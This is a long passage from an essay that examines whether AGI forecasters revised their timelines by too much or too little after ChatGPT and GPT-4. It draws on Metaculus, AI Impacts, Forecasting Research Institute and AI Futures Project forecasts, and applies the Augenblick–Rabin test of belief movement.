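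Carlsmith thinks that people who consider a catastrophe unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over time, because evidence tends to move people towards the truth and they think a catastrophe probably won't happen. Similarly, a forecaster who gives AGI by 2031 a 20% chance should usually expect that figure to fall as 2031 approaches. If it keeps rising, either the evidence is surprising or the forecaster's first estimate was too low.

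To use this argument against the 2023 revisions, critics would need information that the published forecasts don't include. They could have asked each forecaster at the time how likely a model far better than GPT-4 was by 2025, and what probability of AGI by 2040 they would give if it appeared and if it didn't. If the average of those two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, was higher than the forecast they actually gave, the revision after GPT-4 was too small.

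### When small steps are reasonable

*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* responds to the advice that someone whose probability keeps creeping upwards should jump straight to where it is heading. The post describes someone who believes that AI will cause an apocalypse unless somebody first finds a way to make it safe. Each month without a solution makes the apocalypse slightly more likely, while a solution would bring the probability down sharply, so the many small rises balance the unlikely but large fall.

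A timeline can behave in the same way. Suppose a forecaster in 2023 thinks AGI will arrive by 2040 unless progress stalls, and puts the chance of a stall at 60%, spread evenly over the next ten years. The forecast for AGI by 2040 starts at 40%. After one year without a stall it rises to 43%, and after five years to 57%, which doubles the odds. The forecaster can be 70% sure from the start that all five yearly revisions will be upward, but still can't move to 57% at once, because there is a 30% chance that progress stalls in that time and the forecast drops to zero.

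The post responds to the slogan in its title and doesn't contradict Carlsmith, whose waterfall follows the same logic. It also accepts that people should sometimes move all the way, as when their doubts rested on one specific obstacle that AI has since overcome. One reader described reasoning like this. He had given a 30% chance that making language models larger would stop improving them, and he lowered it after GPT-2 and again after GPT-3. The last of his warning signs was Minerva's success at mathematics in 2022. Over the years, his median moved from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035.

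A commenter pointed out that a steady trend in someone's beliefs may also mean that they have revised too much, by counting the same evidence again each time another person comes to expect AGI soon. In that case, they should undo some of their earlier revisions instead of extrapolating them. An outsider who sees only a list of dates can't tell whether a forecaster is counting old evidence again or learning something new each time. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* notes that few people publish enough of their reasoning for others to judge.

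### Reasons to revise sluggishly

When Cotra revised her forecast in August 2022, she knew that a bigger change would make her old one look less reasonable. She thought that holding out some hope for her original view might earn her the most credit with other people, and that this might be influencing her unconsciously. She called this the most important bias suggesting that she had not moved far enough.

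An invented example shows how this would affect a published timeline. A forecaster gave AGI by 2040 a 20% chance last year and now privately thinks 40%. The forecaster dislikes contradicting the last published figure as much as misreporting the new belief, and in each case the discomfort grows with the square of the gap, so the most comfortable figure to publish is 30%, halfway between the two. If the private belief stays at 40%, the forecaster will publish 35% next year and 37.5% the year after. Readers will see three upward revisions, although the forecaster learned everything before the first. The first revision raises the published odds by a factor of 1.7, compared with a factor of 2.7 for the private odds.

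Most published revisions multiplied the odds by about 2, so this kind of caution could hide much of the change in forecasters' views. It should affect named forecasters such as Cotra the most. It can't explain much about the AI Impacts results, because few respondents had a published timeline to defend and the surveys didn't follow the same people from year to year.

People also react too little to strong evidence when they have no reputation at stake, as participants did in Augenblick and colleagues' card experiment. If Cotra had tripled her odds for 2036 in response to a single signal, and had under-reacted as much as those participants, the correct response would have been to multiply her odds by 3.8. The stricter Metaculus forecast implies that the odds of AGI by October 2031 rose almost fivefold between March 2022 and spring 2023, and by the same calculation they should have risen by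 a factor of eight or nine. But Cotra and the Metaculus forecasters received their evidence over time, and the participants over-reacted to weak signals.

AI forecasts provide more direct evidence that the revisions were too small. Hypermind's forecasters and the Persuasion Tournament's superforecasters both underestimated later MMLU scores even though they could see how wrong the first year's forecasts had been. But those forecasts covered a single benchmark over one or a few years, and over-reaction is more common at long horizons. Forecasters who are too slow to revise their predictions of next year's benchmark score may therefore still revise their AGI timelines too much.

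### The computation required

The estimate of the required computation limits how much a timeline shortens when growth is faster. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson estimated this requirement with the same method as Cotra's biological anchors, so an error in that method would affect both. In his summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson called his median of 10^36 FLOP "pretty large".

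The date is very sensitive to the compute requirement. A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* reported that an aggressive version of Davidson's model, with a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP, gave a median date of late 2033 and about a 28% chance of a date before 2030. A forecaster could therefore reach roughly the same date as Crox's late 2034 by lowering the requirement instead of correcting the growth rate.

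The faster the growth, the less the size of the requirement matters, provided the growth continues. Each additional factor of ten adds 1.8 years at growth of 3.6 times a year, and slightly less than one year at 10.7 times. At the faster rate, even a requirement a thousand times larger would delay AGI by only about three years. But Crox expects the recent pace to last only until around 2030. After that, a leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for each new generation of models. He estimates that the earliest physical limit, the supply of energy, would be reached at training runs of about 10^29 FLOP.

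If computation grows 3.6-fold a year from GPT-4's level in early 2023, it reaches that limit in mid-2029. Algorithms that improve threefold a year would multiply this by about 1,000, giving roughly 10^32 FLOP of effective compute. That is half of Crox's requirement, which would put AGI very close, but only a ten-thousandth of Davidson's. Developers would reach Davidson's requirement around 2036 if spending then stopped growing while hardware improved by 35% a year and algorithms kept their pace. They would reach it around 2046 if algorithms also slowed to the 30% a year that Cotra and Davidson assumed.

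The same record of fast growth up to 2029 can therefore support an AGI date near 2030 or in the mid-2040s. Someone in 2023 who knew the true growth rates but trusted Davidson's requirement could still have defended a fairly late median.

### Whether the corrected model fits by luck

Alexander finds it impressive that a model from 2020 needs so little correction. With better estimates of growth in computation and algorithmic progress, its forecast would have looked prescient six years later, and correcting the algorithmic estimate alone would have come close. He says the weighted anchors may have worked as intended, "or maybe it was just good luck".

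*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* rejects this defence. It argues that the computation required for AGI is the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Multiplying rough guesses can work well when each is fairly close. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But if one input is wrong by a factor of thousands, it ruins the estimate, however careful the others are.

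The author is also unimpressed that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Suppose a government economist's forecast of 2.5% growth includes a 10% chance that the Second Coming ends all work and a 10% chance that aliens share their technology. The extremes may balance, but a finance minister who saw them would doubt the rest of the forecast too. Alexander answers that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes Cotra's dates. This shows that the odd anchors did little harm, but not that the remaining one is right.

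The corrected model also can't be checked against an actual arrival date. When Alexander says that 2030 fits, he means that it fits what informed people now believe. Many of them have followed the same trends in computation and read Cotra, Davidson or their successors, so their agreement is weak support for the model.

The corrected model may also be wrong about what caused recent progress. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* attributes much of the speed-up to test-time compute, the computation an AI system uses while answering a question rather than during training. The author estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If that is right, AI kept improving partly through a technique that Cotra's model did not include and that forecasters in early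 2023 had not yet seen in use.

A commenter replied that test-time compute gave AI about two years of progress at almost no cost but can't be scaled up for long, because it soon costs more than hiring people. Alexander also thinks its effect is too small to matter much on a scale spanning many orders of magnitude. A better test of the model would set its inputs using only data from before 2023 and compare its predictions with what AI systems could do in each later year. Crox's rerun can't settle the question, because his growth rates and estimate of automation both draw on data from the years the model would have to predict.

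## What the forecasts did afterwards and what that can show

The three readings of the 2022–2024 revisions imply different later changes. If excitement over ChatGPT led forecasters to revise too much, most should have moved back to later dates as it wore off. If they revised too little, most should have kept moving to earlier dates as they caught up. If they revised by about the right amount, their later changes should have gone in both directions and roughly cancelled out.

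The passage of time alone moves a median forecast later. A median that stays at the same date is therefore a mild continuation of the earlier revision, and one that moves later is a reversal only if it moves by more than the time that has passed.

### The fourth AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts surveyed researchers for a fourth time in December 2024 and announced the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026), the median forecast was 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2098 for full automation of labour (FAOL). Grace and colleagues had reported medians of 2047 and 2116 for October 2023.

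Researchers' timelines kept getting shorter. The median wait for HLMI fell from 24 years to 18, and for FAOL from 93 years to 74. If each target has the same chance of arriving every year, the odds of arrival by the new median date rose by a factor of about 1.5 for HLMI and 1.4 for FAOL, slightly less than the 1.7 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. One of thezvi's readers had predicted that disillusion with language models would make the next survey's timelines much longer, but they got shorter.

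The median forecasts for the two targets were still 56 years apart, and the researchers still couldn't explain the gap. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions into a single estimate. That would change the forecast date, but it would still have moved earlier, because both medians did.

The sample is a bigger worry. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who have been publishing less at those venues. If those researchers expect AGI sooner than their colleagues do, the survey's median is too late, and the error grows with each survey. The shift among all researchers could then be larger than the five years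 the survey found.

By December 2024, OpenAI had also released its first reasoning model. Part of the five-year shift may therefore be a response to new evidence rather than a delayed response to GPT-4.

### Metaculus after 2024

Saved copies of the Metaculus pages show that the crowd's forecasts were unsteady. The stricter of the two AGI questions, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), had a median of January 2032 in a copy from December 2024 and April 2030 in one from February 2025. A Metaculus page by Anthony (2020) listed June 2033 for the same question in late October 2025. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that stores copies of such pages, has April 2033 for 26 February 2026 and September 2032 in its next copy, from 15 March.

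| Date of copy | Stricter question, median | 25% and 75% dates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027, April 2043 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026, April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028, June 2045 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | – |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | – |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | – |

The median date shifted later by more than three years between the February and October 2025 copies, then earlier by seven months in under three weeks in early 2026. Between spring 2023 and July 2026, it moved only one year later, from October 2031 to October 2032. Comparing spring 2023 with February 2025 would show the revision continuing, while using October 2025 instead would show an apparent reversal.

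Even over the whole period, the crowd moved only mildly further toward earlier AGI, after allowing for passing time. In spring 2023 its median was October 2031, 8.5 years away. If the chance of AGI were the same every year and there had been no news, the median in July 2026 would still have been 8.5 years away, at the start of 2035. It was actually October 2032. Without news, three more years without AGI would have cut the chance of AGI by October 2031 from 50% to 35%, but the July 2026 median implies about 44%. The odds of AGI by that date were therefore about 1.5 times what they would have been if the crowd had learned only that AGI had not arrived.

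The weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, had a median of January 2026 in spring 2023. That date passed without a system that met the criteria, which include mastering an old video game. The median was December 2026 in a copy of the page from December 2024, and August 2028 by late July 2026. It had moved more than two and a half years later since spring 2023, but about three and a quarter years had gone by, so the remaining wait had fallen from almost three years to about two. The later date is therefore not a clear reversal. The missed date is also only weak evidence against the 2023 forecast, because under the same assumption of a constant chance, that forecast implied a 44% chance that no system would qualify by July 2026.

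The stricter question had 315 forecasters just before ChatGPT, 1,437 in the December 2024 copy and about 1,800 by late 2025. Its later medians mostly come from people who did not take part in the 2022 forecast, so they are weak evidence of whether the original forecasters had revised their forecasts too much.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a system must be commercially available, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

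The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date as 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates assume that the panel agrees before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' forecast reaches a 50% chance in about 2057. That is when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%), using straight-line interpolation between 2050 and 2065.

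These dates are far later than those on Metaculus, but they don't show a reversal. The panel had not forecast this event before, and it used a demanding definition of AGI.

The institute did repeat one question, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panel members answer it on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

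The same people answered both times, so the rise was not caused by newcomers. It came from slightly more people making large upward revisions than large downward ones. The expected level rose by more than one for 15% of participants and fell by more than one for 11%, while the rest stayed within one level of their earlier answer. This is closer to what we would expect if participants had been about right before than if they were all correcting earlier answers that were too low.

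### Individual forecasters and the AI Futures Project

A comparison from April 2026 followed people who had published at least two dated AGI forecasts. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their predicted dates earlier. In 2025, most of those who revised moved their dates later, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only one person moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised moved earlier. The compiler had to judge which definitions of AGI were similar enough to include, and rounded the forecasts to four dates.

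The AI Futures Project has published a longer record of forecasts by two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. When a forecast names only a year, the project uses the middle of that year. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, AGI median | Lifland, AGI median |
|---|---|---|
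| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, before ChatGPT | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo had made his big revision in 2020, the year of GPT-3, when his median fell from about 2050 to 2030. His forecast moved by only two years across ChatGPT's release. Lifland had discounted early dates because he thought people drawn to AI were biased towards them, but his forecast moved by 12 years between July 2022 and January 2024. He no longer remembers exactly why, and suggests GPT-4 and Cotra's revision as possible reasons.

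If excitement over ChatGPT had caused Lifland's revision, then in 2025 he should have moved his forecast later by more than Kokotajlo, who had been much less excited. From the start of 2025 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later by about three and a half years and Lifland's by about two and a half. Measured from April 2025, the two figures are reversed, so Lifland's forecast did not clearly move more. This suggests that they were reacting to something they had both learned that year. However, they work together and share a forecasting model, so two similar revisions are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

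Their reasons also have little to do with ChatGPT. In February 2025, Kokotajlo said he had moved his forecast later mainly because of an argument by Lifland and a colleague about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work. He thought a slowdown in the gains from initial training had probably made him receptive to it. By November, he thought events were running somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. In July, Lifland pushed his forecast back two years because the group had corrected errors in its model and because of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Since that model was built in 2024, correcting it cannot show that he had over-reacted to GPT-4 in 2023.

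In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again, beginning with software engineering. The group forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, which it defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main evidence was METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate.

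Kokotajlo had estimated that the time horizon doubles every 5.5 months. He cut that to 4 months after METR updated its measurements and tested new models, which shortens the remaining time by about 27%, or roughly a year. He also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, cutting the requirement to a third saves about six more months. On this rough calculation, about two-thirds of his revision came from measurements and a third from a judgement that a sceptic could attribute to salience, as sceptics did with ChatGPT.

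The test's result depends on the month one chooses. In December 2022, Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away. If he had learned nothing since then, his median in January 2026 would have been mid-2030. He named December 2030, which is a slight reversal. By April 2026 the baseline had moved to late 2030 and he named mid-2029, which is a continuation. Lifland's forecasts show a continuation on both dates because he started from 2038.

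Small changes in a reported median may also mean very little. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at the numbers more closely and decided their views were close to Lifland's. The reader concluded that their views were not very stable on reflection.

In autumn 2026, forecasters moved their AGI timelines earlier again after METR published a report based on work inside Anthropic. Zvi, who writes thezvi, reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had both done this by mid-November. He thought these updates went in the right direction, but that many of them made up for an earlier failure to update, because AI companies had already described how fast their internal work was going. He also worried that some people were now moving too far and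 treating superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than just possible. Both complaints concern evidence from 2026, and someone who ignored company statements that year may still have responded sensibly to GPT-4.

### The test of Augenblick and Rabin

The continuation-or-reversal test looks only at the direction of each change. Augenblick and Rabin compare how much a belief moves with how much more certain the forecaster becomes. For a probability *p*,

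movement = sum of the squared changes in *p*

uncertainty = *p*(1 − *p*)

Uncertainty peaks at 0.25 when the forecast is 50% and falls to zero when the answer is known. If a forecaster follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates this with two fair coins. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to 0% and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the uncertainty at the start.

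The proof takes one line. When a forecaster moves from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

A coherent forecaster's *q* averages out to *p*, so this difference averages out to zero.

In August 2022, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The movement, which is the square of that change, was 0.20², or 0.04. Her uncertainty rose by 0.10, from 0.1275 to 0.2275. On average, uncertainty should fall by as much as belief moves. Here, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14, which on its face looks like over-reaction.

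A coherent forecaster could easily have made the same revision. Suppose that in 2020 the forecaster at 15% expected news by 2022 that would either raise the forecast to 35% or lower it to 5%. The average of those two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must equal 15%, so the forecaster must have given the rise a one-third chance.

| Revision | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
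|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% to 35% | 1/3 | 0.04 | −0.10 | +0.14 |
| 15% to 5% | 2/3 | 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Average | – | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

This forecaster is coherent by construction and still gets Cotra's result a third of the time. The formula also gives a positive difference for every move from below 50% towards 50%, whether the forecaster moved too far or not far enough. If Cotra had under-reacted and the evidence justified 45%, her difference would still be 0.14.

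Forecasters can expect such results. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the forecast for an automated coder, the AI Futures Project replied that uncertainty ought to fall on average but "could easily go up". If the milestone came to look more distant, the probability would spread over more of the later years.

### How many forecasts the test would need

A single path can fail the test only if it contains a lot of movement. A quantity that is never negative can exceed twenty times its average at most 5% of the time. Someone who starts at 15% should move by at most 0.1275 on average, so their total movement can exceed 2.55 at most 5% of the time. It would take more than 60 revisions as large as Cotra's to reach 2.55. Augenblick and Rabin derive lower cutoffs, such as 2.69 instead of 5 for someone who starts at 50%, but they show that no single path can fail by moving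 too little. Critics who think a particular forecaster under-reacted therefore cannot use the test unless they have other forecasts to combine with that forecaster's.

With many paths, one can average the differences and test whether the average is further from zero than would be expected by chance. Augenblick and Rabin advise doing this only if the data contain a total movement of at least 3. A revision the size of Cotra's adds 0.04, so reaching 3 would take 75 independent revisions of that size.

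Detecting a realistic bias would take far more revisions. When the test was applied to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, it showed that they moved their forecasts 20% more than they should have. In the two-outcome example above, a bias of 20% would change the average difference by only 0.004, while a single revision typically differs from the average by about 0.1. Distinguishing the bias from chance would therefore take roughly 2,400 independent revisions.

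AGI forecasts come nowhere near that number, because they respond to the same news. If any two forecasters' differences have a correlation *r*, then *n* of them carry as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 75 forecasters are worth about two, and adding more never raises the figure above two. The correlation here is invented, but nearly everyone in the April 2026 comparison moved in the same direction in each period. Seventy-five people who all raised their forecasts after ChatGPT would fail the test spectacularly if one treated them as independent, even if each had responded correctly to a single surprising event.

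Another reason most published AGI forecasts don't qualify is that they give an expected or median arrival date, not a probability. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of reported expectations, however erratic, can show that a person is incoherent if nothing else about their distribution is known. A probability has to stay between 0% and 100%, which gives a scale for judging how large a movement is, but an expected or median date has no such scale. Kokotajlo's forecast moved from 2027 to 2030 and back to 2029, which could be erratic or ordinary depending on how widely he spread his probability.

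Augenblick and Rabin also compare their test with one that checks whether each change tends to undo the previous one, as the continuation-or-reversal test does. They expect that kind of test to be better at catching people who over-react and then promptly correct themselves, but the tester must decide how long the correction should take. That choice matters for the record since 2023, because a critic who allowed two years would find a reversal in late 2025, while one who allowed three would find most individuals moving earlier again.

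### What later evidence can prove about a 2023 forecast

In 2026, forecasters moved their AGI timelines earlier, largely because of reasoning models and AI agents that could work on longer tasks. Nobody had seen either in spring 2023. Suppose a forecaster at that time gave AGI by 2035 a 40% chance and thought it 30% likely that some method would let models reason at length within three years. The forecaster would raise the AGI forecast to 60% if such a method appeared and lower it to about 31% if none did. The 2023 forecast was coherent, and a rise to 60% after the method appeared would be no evidence that the forecaster had under-reacted to GPT-4.

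To make that case, a critic would have to show that the 30% was too low given what people knew in 2023. The same applies to a critic who cites the measured growth in effective compute, since much of that measurement relies on data that did not yet exist. Sceptics who cite the slower progress that forecasters saw in 2025 would likewise have to show that the revisions were too large given what people knew when they made them.

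The targets have also kept changing. Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project decided that its dates would assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down. Its members had not previously agreed whether to assume this. A forecaster who thinks a slowdown is likely would give an earlier date under the new rule without having learned anything new about AI.

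Forecasts of nearer events can be scored without waiting for AGI, but they test a different skill. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted that the best time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' forecast was therefore probably too low. But on benchmarks for 2025, forecasters predicted more progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* advises forecasters as a whole not to update much on that result.

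Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so the scores have some bearing on timelines. But a forecaster can expect AI to score very well on benchmarks and still expect AGI late if they think benchmarks measure little of what AGI needs. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives this as the main obstacle to checking experts' calibration. The paper also shows that experts disagree widely about nearer events. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%.

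Even the arrival of AGI would not show how much forecasters should have revised their timelines. The table gives the probabilities that AGI does and does not arrive by the end of 2030 under the stricter Metaculus forecasts from before and after ChatGPT and GPT-4, assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival. It also includes an invented forecaster who over-reacted and expected AGI within three years.

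| Forecast | Median | Chance of AGI by end of 2030 | Chance of no AGI by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 2040 | 28% | 72% |
| Metaculus, spring 2023 | 2031 | 47% | 53% |
| Over-excited forecaster, spring 2023 | 2026 | 83% | 17% |

The over-excited forecaster will have the best score if AGI arrives by then, and the forecast from before ChatGPT will have it if AGI doesn't, so the moderate revision can't come first. On a single yes-or-no question, whoever put the most probability on the right answer always scores highest, however weak their reasons were. Testing whether moderate revisions are best would require many comparable events, so that the extreme forecasters lose on some of them.

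People may not agree on when AGI has arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a survey of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, while 52% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and may not be typical, but it includes people who already count the earliest forecasts as correct and others who would say those forecasts are still far from coming true.
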